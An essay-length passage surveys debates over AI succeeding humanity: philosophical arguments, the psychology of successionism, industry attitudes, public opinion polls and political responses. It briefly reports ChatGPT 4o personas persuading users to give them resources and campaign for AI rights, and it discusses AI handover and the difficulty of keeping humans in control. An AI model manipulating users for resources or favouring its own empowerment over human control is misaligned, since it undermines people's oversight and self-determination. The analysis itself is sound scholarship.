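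The comparison between AI and children works less well as an argument for succession. Children usually inherit when their parents die, and living parents don't have to give up their homes. One couple's decision to leave everything to an AI also gives it no claim to other people's property. Most people want their human children to inherit the future, as Kulveit points out, so the comparison gives those children a better claim than AI. Anyone who takes it seriously should also be more concerned that companies copy, sell and delete AI systems, which nobody may do to a child, than that AI has yet to inherit.

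In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça hold that humans have intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent human extinction. They consider humanoid robots as successors only if a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus makes extinction unavoidable.

This proposal is a backup in case humanity dies out, so it gives nobody a reason to cause extinction. If humanity were certain to die out, leaving conscious and decent beings behind would seem better than leaving none. But robots that could mine metal, generate power and build more robots without human help would not need living humans either, so building them would carry some risk of causing human extinction. Their makers would need to be sure that the robots would never act before humanity had died out, which is much of the problem of controlling advanced AI.

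### Possible successors and likely ones

A successionist can defend the claim that some succession might one day be good by describing wise and happy machines. Kulveit objects that people then rely on a much stronger claim, that the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. These would come out of a commercial and military race, before anyone had settled what makes a machine's life worth living, and imagining a succession in which everything has gone right provides no evidence about how that race would end.

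Kulveit allows that a future humanity might choose to hand over power after long reflection. He thinks present humanity is far from ready, because individuals could become much wiser and societies could make much better collective decisions. He also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight, since more capable systems will be more persuasive whether or not they are wiser. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an earlier OpenAI model, persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, but few people would want that model to run the world.

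A good succession would also need consent. Kulveit argues that because most people do not want succession, the main ways to bring it about are force and trickery. He also argues that no generation has the right to end humanity on behalf of all the others. A referendum would not fully answer these objections, because a majority cannot consent to the deaths of a minority, and a vote to give up control permanently would bind people who are not yet born.

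Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such powerful AI at all. When Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles for Anthropic's model Claude, participants could suggest changes to the system but could not decide against having one. AI companies can answer that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either, and that elected governments can still forbid what they dislike. That answer is reasonable for a useful tool, but much weaker for a system that might leave elected governments unable to forbid anything.

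The objection about permission does not apply to a voluntary succession. Over two centuries, more and more families might choose to raise AI children instead of human ones, until the last human dies of old age. Nobody would have been forced or deceived, and the machines might be as conscious and kind as successionists hope. Someone who still thinks this would be a terrible loss needs a reason to care about humanity in particular.

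### Taking humanity's side

Bernard Williams gave a reason to side with humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined that benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know far more than people do come to Earth and conclude that it would be better to remove humanity. Some humans might find the aliens' arguments convincing and want to help. Williams would ask those people which side they were on. He thought it was enough that humans matter to one another. He didn't claim that they matter most from the universe's point of view, because he didn't think the universe has one.

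Julian Savulescu objected that racists could defend themselves in the same way. Verdon makes a similar comparison when he lists "team human" after family, tribe and nation as one more group that people are born to favour. The comparison is fair up to a point, since people have used group loyalty to excuse terrible crimes. But ordinary morality allows some partiality, within limits. A mother does nothing wrong by carrying her own child out of a fire before a stranger's, but it would be monstrous for her to push the stranger's child back in. Similarly, partiality to humans could justify refusing to hand over the world, but not tormenting conscious machines.

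Conscious machines might be partial to their own kind for equally good reasons. This doesn't refute Williams, but it makes creating such machines more dangerous, because each group could be justified in protecting itself from the other.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of what he called conservatism bears more directly on the peaceful case. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, and not just the amount of value in the world. The owner of a good painting may refuse to have it destroyed in exchange for a slightly better one. Human life is also an existing valuable thing, so its gradual disappearance would be a loss even if the replacement were somewhat better. This reason is not absolute, and it might give way if the replacement were vastly better. A successionist would then have to show that the improvement would be vast, which is much harder than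 showing that an improvement is possible.

Ball defends human primacy on historical grounds. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued in an October 2026 lecture that humans built society and civilisation, and that AI systems may join the conversation but must accept that it is a human one. He called this attitude "human chauvinism". The article shares his conclusion but objects that he said too little about virtue or value to explain why human primacy is worth having. His argument could also stop favouring humans. Having built a civilisation gives people some claim to run it, but if machines did most of the building from now on, the same principle would slowly transfer that claim to them.

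Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the ranking of minds that the case for greater value depends on. In a 2024 essay for *Noema*, she objected to calling AI "superhuman" because it does certain tasks better than people. She argued that this comparison reduces a human being to a performer of tasks, leaving out feeling, care and responsibility. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares today's AI systems to mirrors that reflect humanity's recorded past. A reflection can be sharp and useful, but it has no life of its own, and people who look to it for guidance may repeat old patterns when they should choose new ones.

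Her point about tasks remains valid however capable AI becomes, since a machine could outperform every paid worker without caring about anything. Her comparison of AI to a mirror is now less convincing as a description of what AI can do, because AI systems have produced mathematical results that were not in the recorded past. The comparison could still be right about what AI systems feel, since the ability to prove a theorem doesn't show whether a system feels anything. Vallor's objections are therefore strongest against people who would hand the world over to machines like today's. A successionist who requires consciousness and care already agrees with her that ability is not enough.

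### Why the view spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his October 2025 essay is about why people might adopt it whether or not it is true. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicts between a person's beliefs are uncomfortable, so ideas that resolve them tend to spread. Nobody has to design such an ideology. Many people combine old ideas in new ways, most combinations disappear, and a few catch on because they make many people feel better.

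He finds five tensions around AI that successionism could relieve. The table's last column applies the same kind of explanation to AI safety work.

| Tension | How successionism relieves it | How AI safety work could relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers know the risks but want to see themselves as good | Building AI is heroic | Making AI safe is heroic |
| People are sad that machines may make them obsolete | Humanity passes the world on to greater heirs | Humans may keep an important role after all |
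| A catastrophe is dreadful to think about | The end of humanity is not a catastrophe | Dread becomes a task with a purpose |
| People want to be on the winning side | AI is going to win | Later generations will be grateful for the warning |
| Progress has usually been good, but AI looks dangerous | Replacement is the next stage of progress | Safe AI will bring the benefits of progress |

Kulveit traces successionism to several older sources. Misanthropy and guilt about the environment make the loss of humanity seem smaller. The charge of speciesism draws on campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, and the idea of AIs as humanity's children comes from Moravec. Successionism also shares with many earlier ideologies the claim to know where history is going. Kulveit sees a resemblance to the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed, violence and the victory of the strong, and notes that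 Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" paraphrases the Futurist leader Marinetti. AI systems are a new factor, because they can spread ideas themselves. A chatbot persona that persuades users it is conscious gets more of their attention and help, so personas that make such claims may multiply.

One reader commented that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments; Kulveit had put his counter-arguments in an appendix. The reader added that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety, and that the safety movement could use this one as a new weapon against its enemies. Another reader strongly disagreed, saying that people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity endanger it, and that Kulveit had shown how a person could become one of them. Kulveit accepted that he should have used several different examples. He said he had somewhat overlapping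 concerns about the ideology of AI doom and had made notes for a post about it.

The first reader was right about the limits of the method. The last column of the table suggests that either side can tell a comforting story, so the comfort can't show which side is mistaken. Kulveit's account is more useful as a warning to individuals. Someone whose new theory turns her from a possible villain into a hero has a good reason to check it again, whatever the theory is. A survey could also test his expectation that the tension is greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI. The essay supports his account with quotations, which show that some people hold these ideas but not why they adopted them.

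Others explain the appeal differently. The speaker in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), an interview, blames a fragmented society in which tired and lonely people have lost faith in one another. The speaker says some people present this loss of faith as a more enlightened outlook instead of repairing institutions and local networks of care. Kirsch, in The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, thinks the attraction is moral. People who are committed to science but long for an absolute purpose can find one in a sacrifice for the sake of the universe. If Kulveit is right, the view should be most common inside AI companies, but if loneliness is the cause, it should also be common among isolated people who have never worked on AI.

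### What people at AI companies believe

Faggella has tried to bring AI researchers together to discuss successors. The symposium that Wired reported on took place in 2025 in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella told the reporter that it focused on "posthuman transition" rather than on AI that remains humanity's tool forever. According to Wired, he advertised a guest list with researchers from all the top Western AI laboratories. A New York symposium followed in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel covered for Vox in May 2026.

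Attendance shows that some laboratory staff find the subject interesting enough to give up an afternoon, and that they can discuss it without much embarrassment. This matters because they may build such systems. But attendance doesn't show that they agree with the host, since people also go to such events to argue, meet investors or see the house. It also doesn't show how common the view is. Twenty guests from companies with 10,000 employees in total would be one employee in 500, and they would have been chosen by an organiser who wanted people interested in his idea. It would be easier to establish the view's influence by looking at what companies train their systems to do, or at who has the authority to stop a project.

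Press reports often go beyond such evidence. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* draws on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price that calls people in this camp the "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline refers to a secret hope, while the article says that some industry figures are "pretty okay" with humanity being subjugated, replaced or wiped out. Accepting an outcome is different from hoping for it, though neither is reassuring in people with the power to bring it about.

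In November 2026 the heads of two of the largest AI companies publicly opposed handing control to AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic disputed this. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Amodei called the suggestion that he held such a view "absurd". He wrote that the old argument against autocracy, that efficiency can't justify giving up self-determination, applies word for word to government by AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that "people should always be in control of the future" and that this requirement should constrain AI progress, according to ANI's *Human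 control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

These statements don't settle what the staff believe. The Axios story relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's rivals had an interest in its spread. The chief executives know that a handover would be very unpopular, which gives them a reason to deny wanting one. Amodei's denial deserves some weight because it matches what he had published for years. An old Anthropic slide that came out in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which counts against his denial, but one slide is weak evidence of a company's intentions.

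In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that Amodei has been consistent and thinks the real problem is that no company has a workable alternative. He argues that every plan to build superintelligence and keep humans in charge is either unstable or leads to something worse than a handover, so the only way to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence. That judgement may be too pessimistic. Boaz Barak, whose proposal he discusses, thinks well-behaved AI systems could help people monitor the others and keep the dangerous ones weak, but also says this will fail on the present course. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted in the post, says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up speeding it up and giving more of themselves to it. If so, companies could hand over control even if almost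 none of their employees were successionists.

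## What surveys and experiments show about public attitudes

Torres and Kulveit both argue that most people do not want AI to succeed humanity. They are probably right, but pollsters have rarely asked about this. The closest polls concern a brain chip for the respondent, enhanced people in general, or the chance that AI will kill everyone. An answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others, since someone might refuse an implant but not mind if a neighbour has one, or accept living alongside posthumans but not want them to replace ordinary humans. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States.

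### Wanting an implant

YouGov's *Computer chip technology* reports a 2024 survey in 17 countries and territories, in which 20 percent of respondents said they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain. The figure was 25 percent for men and 15 percent for women. The share who would go through with the operation is probably lower.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021 for *AI and Human Enhancement*. Seventy-eight percent said they would not want a chip that let them process information better, and 20 percent said they would. Only 5 percent had heard a lot about the idea, so most people were reacting to a short description of something they had barely thought about.

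When Pew asked a similar question in March 2016, 66 percent did not want the chip and 32 percent did, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Interest may have fallen over the next five years, but the 2016 question described a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information", which sounds more attractive than the later wording. In 2016, 69 percent were worried about such chips and 34 percent were enthusiastic, so at least a few people were both.

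Support depends much more on the implant's purpose than on these differences. In 2021, 77 percent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, and only 8 percent opposed them. Sixty-four percent favoured using implants to treat mental decline in old age. Opinion divided almost evenly on turning thoughts into text, with 32 percent for and 34 percent against. Searching the internet by thought was the least popular use, with 25 percent for and 42 percent against. Of the uses on Pew's list, it most resembles Altman's wish to think something and have ChatGPT respond.

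Pew found that 59 percent of Americans would consider the widespread use of brain chips more acceptable if people could switch them on and off. A widely read account, *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022), made the public sound far keener by reporting that six in ten would consider having such an implant. People can find chips more acceptable without wanting one, and 78 percent of the same respondents said they would not want a chip themselves.

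### Living with enhanced people

Pew also asked whether the widespread use of chips to improve thinking would be good or bad for society. Of those surveyed, 56 percent said it would be a bad idea, 13 percent said it would be a good one, and 31 percent were unsure. Since 78 percent did not want a chip themselves, at least 22 percent of the sample did not want one but also did not call their widespread use bad for society.

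Many respondents shared the worries of enhancement's critics. If chips became widespread, 57 percent expected the gap between rich and poor to grow, and only 10 percent expected it to shrink. As Fukuyama had feared, 60 percent thought that most people would feel pressure to get a chip. This is a little surprising because 78 percent did not want one, and people feel less pressure when most others are also refusing. Respondents may have been imagining a later time when most people had accepted the chips. UPI (2016) reported that 63 percent of respondents in the 2016 survey thought enhanced people would feel superior to everyone else. Such feelings are the third step in the argument of Annas and colleagues, but they are far less extreme than the slaughter it warns of.

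Only 24 percent of Americans thought chips would improve people's decisions, while 31 percent thought chips would make decisions worse and 42 percent expected no change. These expectations contrast with Walker's hope that posthumans would be wiser than humans.

Overall, 63 percent agreed that using chips in this way "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross". Highly religious people were more likely to agree (81 percent) than those with low religious commitment (half), while 61 percent of atheists saw the chips as one more attempt by humans to better themselves. Pew also asked whether people worried more that government would go too far in regulating chips or not far enough. Among Democrats and those leaning Democratic, 64 percent said not far enough, while 62 percent of Republicans and those leaning Republican said too far.

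Questions about posthumans themselves are much rarer. The closest come from the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, a nationally representative survey of Americans by the nonprofit research group Sentience Institute. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71 percent of respondents in 2023 supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, 72 percent supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59 percent opposed uploading minds to computers. In the first wave, which covered 1,232 people in late 2021, support for the two bans was 63 and 65 percent. The release of ChatGPT between the two waves may explain some of the rise.

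These are large majorities for a drastic policy, but it is unclear what people thought they were banning. "AI-enhanced human" could describe a paralysed man who moves a cursor with the help of machine learning, or someone who has merged with a superintelligence. If the same public answered both surveys, at least 48 percent of people would have to support both implants for paralysed patients and the ban. Those views are compatible if people don't count such patients as enhanced. The survey about the ban also asked people to agree or disagree with statements, which tends to produce more agreement than asking them to choose between two opposing views.

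Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a more favourable result. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Respondents judged six possible benefits of "superhuman AI" as reasons to build it. "Expanding human capabilities and consciousness" was the least popular, but 53 percent called it a good reason and 23 percent a bad one. Slightly more, 58 percent, called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason.

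A majority supported a ban on enhanced humans in one survey, while a majority in another saw enhancement as a good reason for building AI. The different wording probably explains much of this gap. "Robot-human hybrid" brings films to mind, while "expanding human capabilities" could mean almost any improvement. A respondent can also see many good reasons for building AI and still oppose it.

### Superintelligence and human survival

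In October 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who was campaigning for limits on AI, said that 91 percent of Americans want safeguards, 74 percent distrust AI executives, and 73 percent fear for human survival. All three figures match Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September.

Each figure combines a stronger and a weaker answer. Seventy-four percent said it was very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 17 percent said it was somewhat important. Forty-five percent had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 29 percent answered "not so much". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. The first two figures are fair summaries, because most of the people in them chose the stronger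 answer. "Fear for human survival" is a rather strong description of the third, because nearly half of the 73 percent were only somewhat concerned about a potential threat.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing harm on their own. Humans were the greater worry for 52 percent, and AI agents for 33 percent.

Two weeks earlier, Politico had published a poll of 2,064 adults by the firm Public First. The figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, so 37 percent saw more than a moderate risk. Supporters of the two parties gave similar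 answers.

| Poll | Sample | Danger to humanity | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | – | 68% for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, 25% against |
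| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% call extinction likely | – |
| Bryson Gillette, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 66% call possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 30% never build it, 34% only once it is shown to be safe |

Three polls in a single month put support for halting AI development at 30, 48 and 68 percent. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that fast, and the polls offered different choices. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which probably drew many people who would otherwise have chosen a halt. Politico's respondents could choose only a pause, continued development or "don't know". Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described a bill and asked whether people supported or opposed it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63 percent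 of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats supported it. The bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the result does not show how many people wanted the permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, in which most people wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. This suggests that slowing down is the most popular choice when it is offered.

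*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll in which 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Some may have thought that nothing could be done, and others probably did not hold their answer very firmly. The poll came before the warnings and resignations at AI companies that September, and nobody appears to have repeated its questions since.

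None of these polls measures attitudes to succession, because a person could fear a murderous AI and still welcome a gentle one. The nearest evidence is in the Bryson Gillette survey, where 65 percent called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Almost the same share, 66 percent, said this of extinction, so people seem to object to losing control even when death isn't mentioned. But respondents had just read that critics warn of "extreme risks", and they were not told whether the machines making decisions would be wise, conscious or kind.

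The survey also found that support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI or machine learning, at 52 percent. Heavily regulated development was still the most popular approach in that group, so some of them must have supported both.

### How bad extinction seems

Most people surveyed think human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), between 66 and 70 percent of respondents said it would be a bad outcome if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, 6.5 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The samples were small, with 185 and 251 people in the United States and 143 in China.

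The 6.5 to 9 percent who answered "good" were not necessarily successionists. Most participants assumed that extinction meant a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused great suffering, and the question did not mention successors. People who dislike humanity would have answered "good" along with those who hope for better minds, and a successionist who wanted a slow, voluntary change might well have answered "bad".

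Coleman and colleagues also asked people how likely extinction was this century. The median answer was 5 percent in the first American survey and 15 percent in China. But people said the chance would have to reach 30 percent in the United States, or 40 percent in China, for prevention to be society's highest priority. When Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth, after healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

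The researchers then tried to change this ranking by asking some of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median chance of extinction that people required from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it did not measurably change how they ranked extinction against other problems. Bostrom's argument from enormous numbers assumes that people who accept the stakes will change their priorities, but the participants in this experiment mostly did not.

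Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's claim about the last few deaths. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The first step, from no deaths to 80 percent, kills four times as many people as the second, from 80 percent to everyone, but only the second ends humanity's future. The researchers classed participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they judged the second step to be worse than the first.

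Different groups answered different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded people to think about long-term consequences. The last one also said that if humanity survived, it would go on for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression.

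| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one had 855. All the increases over the basic question were significant except the American one for sterility. The share also rose among Oxford students, from 37 to 77 percent. Of 28 people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 found extinction uniquely bad even without the description.

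The results suggest two reasons why people do not see extinction as Parfit and Bostrom did. They focus on the victims, which is why their answers change when the question is about zebras or sterility, and they do not usually picture a wonderful future. In an earlier study by the same researchers, Americans expected the future to be about as good as the present, so they would see extinction as a much smaller loss than Bostrom does.

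This result gives some support to the view that a posthuman future is worth protecting, but the happy future in the experiment belongs to humans who have not uploaded their minds or grown new kinds of brains. People who care a great deal about protecting that future might feel nothing for 10⁵² emulated lives. Participants who read about the good future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the basic question did not mention, and this may explain some of the increase. The difference matters here because Moravec and his successors claim that machines could carry on knowledge and culture without us.

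### Podcast guests on successors

Polls rarely record the reasons for people's views. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for reasons in transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The study was first released in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers almost all of episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026.

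Koçak and colleagues used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and break each summary into chains of reasoning, each made up of a conclusion and the premises that support it. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and added premises that the speaker seemed to take for granted. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation.

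This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. When the researchers compared optimists with pessimists on that subject, about 40 percent of the basic disagreements were over causes, 26 percent over forecasts, and only 11 percent over values. For example, Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Yann LeCun both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control.

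Succession comes up in only a handful of chains. In the largest group, seven chains from six speakers, the speakers say AI will make humans obsolete and replace them as a successor species. Koçak and colleagues class these chains as pessimistic. In three other chains, each from a different speaker, the speakers say future generations could be people, machines or hybrids, and that none of these is inherently threatening. One speaker thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because AI might go on to do something interesting. Another wanted to shut down the large computer clusters and thought biological enhancement could produce safer humans, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan.

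Values seem to matter more in these chains than in the debate as a whole. Four speakers said machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died, and the study counts them as optimists. Two others said machines would outlast humans over cosmic time, and the study counts them as pessimists. The two groups make almost the same forecast but differ on whether they regard the machines as a continuation of humanity or as what comes after it.

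The study offers some evidence of which arguments exist, but its six speakers are far too few to show how common a view is, even among experts. Fridman also chose the guests, and many of them may never have been asked about successors.

### Whether the framing changes opinions

Nordmann thought that ethical concern was scarce, and that speculation about distant technologies used it up. Critics of existential risk research often similarly argue that talk of extinction by AI draws attention away from biased software, false information and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. All three included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 Britons.

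Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

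Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

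Concern among ordinary readers therefore seems less scarce than Nordmann supposed. But Hoes and Gilardi used only five headlines and measured the effect immediately, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also provide little evidence about research funders or legislators, who have fixed budgets and limited time and may have to drop one subject to take up another.

The second experiment included questions about AI policy, so it comes close to testing whether the way people hear about the future changes what they want governments to do. But its headlines were about risks and benefits, not posthumans. No published experiment seems to have presented a posthuman future in different ways (as a good to protect, a remedy, a threat or an acceptable replacement) and then measured support for a policy. Claims that transhumanist language makes the public more willing to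 accept dangerous technology, or puts people off sensible precautions, therefore lack direct evidence.

Schubert and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt. One group could read about a peaceful and happy future in which humans live on, a second about one in which their enhanced descendants do, and a third about one in which conscious machines do after the last human has died of old age. All three futures would be equally happy, last equally long and preserve knowledge and culture equally well. Researchers could then ask each group how bad it would be to lose that future, and whether governments should ban brain implants or superintelligence. If the answers were the same in all three groups, Bostrom's broad use of "humanity" would match what people care about. If concern fell sharply when no humans remained, most people would be closer to Williams. The original British experiment used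 about 250 people for each version, so this study would need fewer than 1,000.

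## How politicians, churches and lawmakers have responded

Politicians took up the language of replacement without waiting for evidence about how voters would respond. An early source of that language was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. Its signatories wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should automate even fulfilling jobs and develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and they did not want unelected technology leaders to make such decisions. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, who had registered a new AI company the month the letter was published.

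Signatories could support the six-month pause whether they hoped for a machine successor in a hundred years and wanted time to make it safer, or thought any successor would be a disaster. Within days, Gebru and three colleagues with whom she had written a well-known critique of language models objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary dangers and neglected people whom AI was already harming. They blamed longtermism. In their view, the letter's warning against replacing humanity came from the same set of ideas that, according to Gebru and Torres, makes some people want to replace it.

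In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a short statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei both signed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament on 13 September and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change.

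This second statement mentions extinction but no successor. It covers an AI that helps a terrorist spread a virus and then stops working, as well as one that takes over the planet. Leaving out a successor probably made the statement easier for a cautious official to repeat, since she did not have to take a position on nonhuman minds. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more cautious still. It regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The preamble also mentions interfaces between machines and brains, but as a means of manipulating people.

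### Thiel's hesitation and Musk's bootloader

In June 2025 the *New York Times* released an interview with Peter Thiel in which the columnist Ross Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes.

Torres points out that just before asking Thiel whether the human race should endure, Douthat had said that a number of people deeply involved in AI see it as "a mechanism for transhumanism". Thiel was answering with that in mind. The question can mean whether people should go on living or whether they should stay as they are. Thiel wants a radically altered body, so he had an honest reason to hesitate over the second meaning but not the first, and he could have separated them himself.

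Thiel's hesitation when asked whether he wanted the human species to endure became better known than his answer, which was yes. In *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, Hayward (2026) wrote that the people in charge of AI companies don't seem to like the rest of the species very much, and cited Thiel's pause as evidence but left out his answer. Senator Bernie Sanders included the answer when he used the interview in October 2026, but presented it as grudging.

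Musk wrote on X that month that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great condition of success for a biological bootloader, a metaphor Altman had used in 2017. Sanders took Musk to mean that humans are only a step on the way to digital superintelligence. A Guardian column, which Spritzler reposted in *Beware of the New Silicon Valley Wannabe Transhuman Gods Amongst Us*, had similarly interpreted an earlier Musk post as reducing humanity's role in cosmic history to that of start-up code.

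The post can also be read more mildly, because it describes what would count as success for a species that starts up a greater intelligence and doesn't say that the species must then disappear. Musk had also testified six months earlier that he thought Page was insane for accepting humanity's end, and he presents Neuralink as a way for people to keep up.

But Musk's use of the bootloader image has changed. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, and called it unfortunate that this was increasingly probable. By 2026 he used the word "great" about much the same role. Sanders could therefore reasonably say that Musk now finds something to celebrate in this future, though one sentence on social media is weak evidence of what Musk would accept for the people in it.

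In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed a law to protect the public from AI (US Senate, 2026). Its findings include statements by the people building the technology, which would be hard for executives to dismiss as a politician's exaggeration. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the findings include Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", his prediction that robots will replace all jobs, and Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". These remarks were warnings about danger and lost work. Statements about merging and successors became central to Sanders's case only in the autumn.

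### Sanders on transhumanism

In December 2025, Sanders (2025) described a very real fear that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, in *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?* The following April, in a comment for *The Nation*, Sanders (2026) listed the loss of that control alongside robot soldiers, authoritarianism and data centres' electricity use. In both pieces, the danger is that people might build something they can't regulate.

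In his mid-October column for *The Atlantic*, which Desde Abajo published in translation as *No dejemos que las grandes tecnologías dicten el camino de la humanidad* (2026), Sanders begins by asking whether humans should go on controlling the planet or give way to another dominant species. He says some of the richest people in the world believe they can create a superior one. He first cites Altman, who wrote in his essay on merging that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Sanders concludes that Altman offers people a choice between extinction and merging with machines. He traces such ideas to transhumanism, which he calls a formerly marginal ideology in Silicon Valley, and says its followers expect posthumans who never make mistakes, conquer the universe and live forever. He writes that he could laugh this off as teenage science fiction if the people who believed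 it were not the most powerful in the world and spending enormous sums to make it real.

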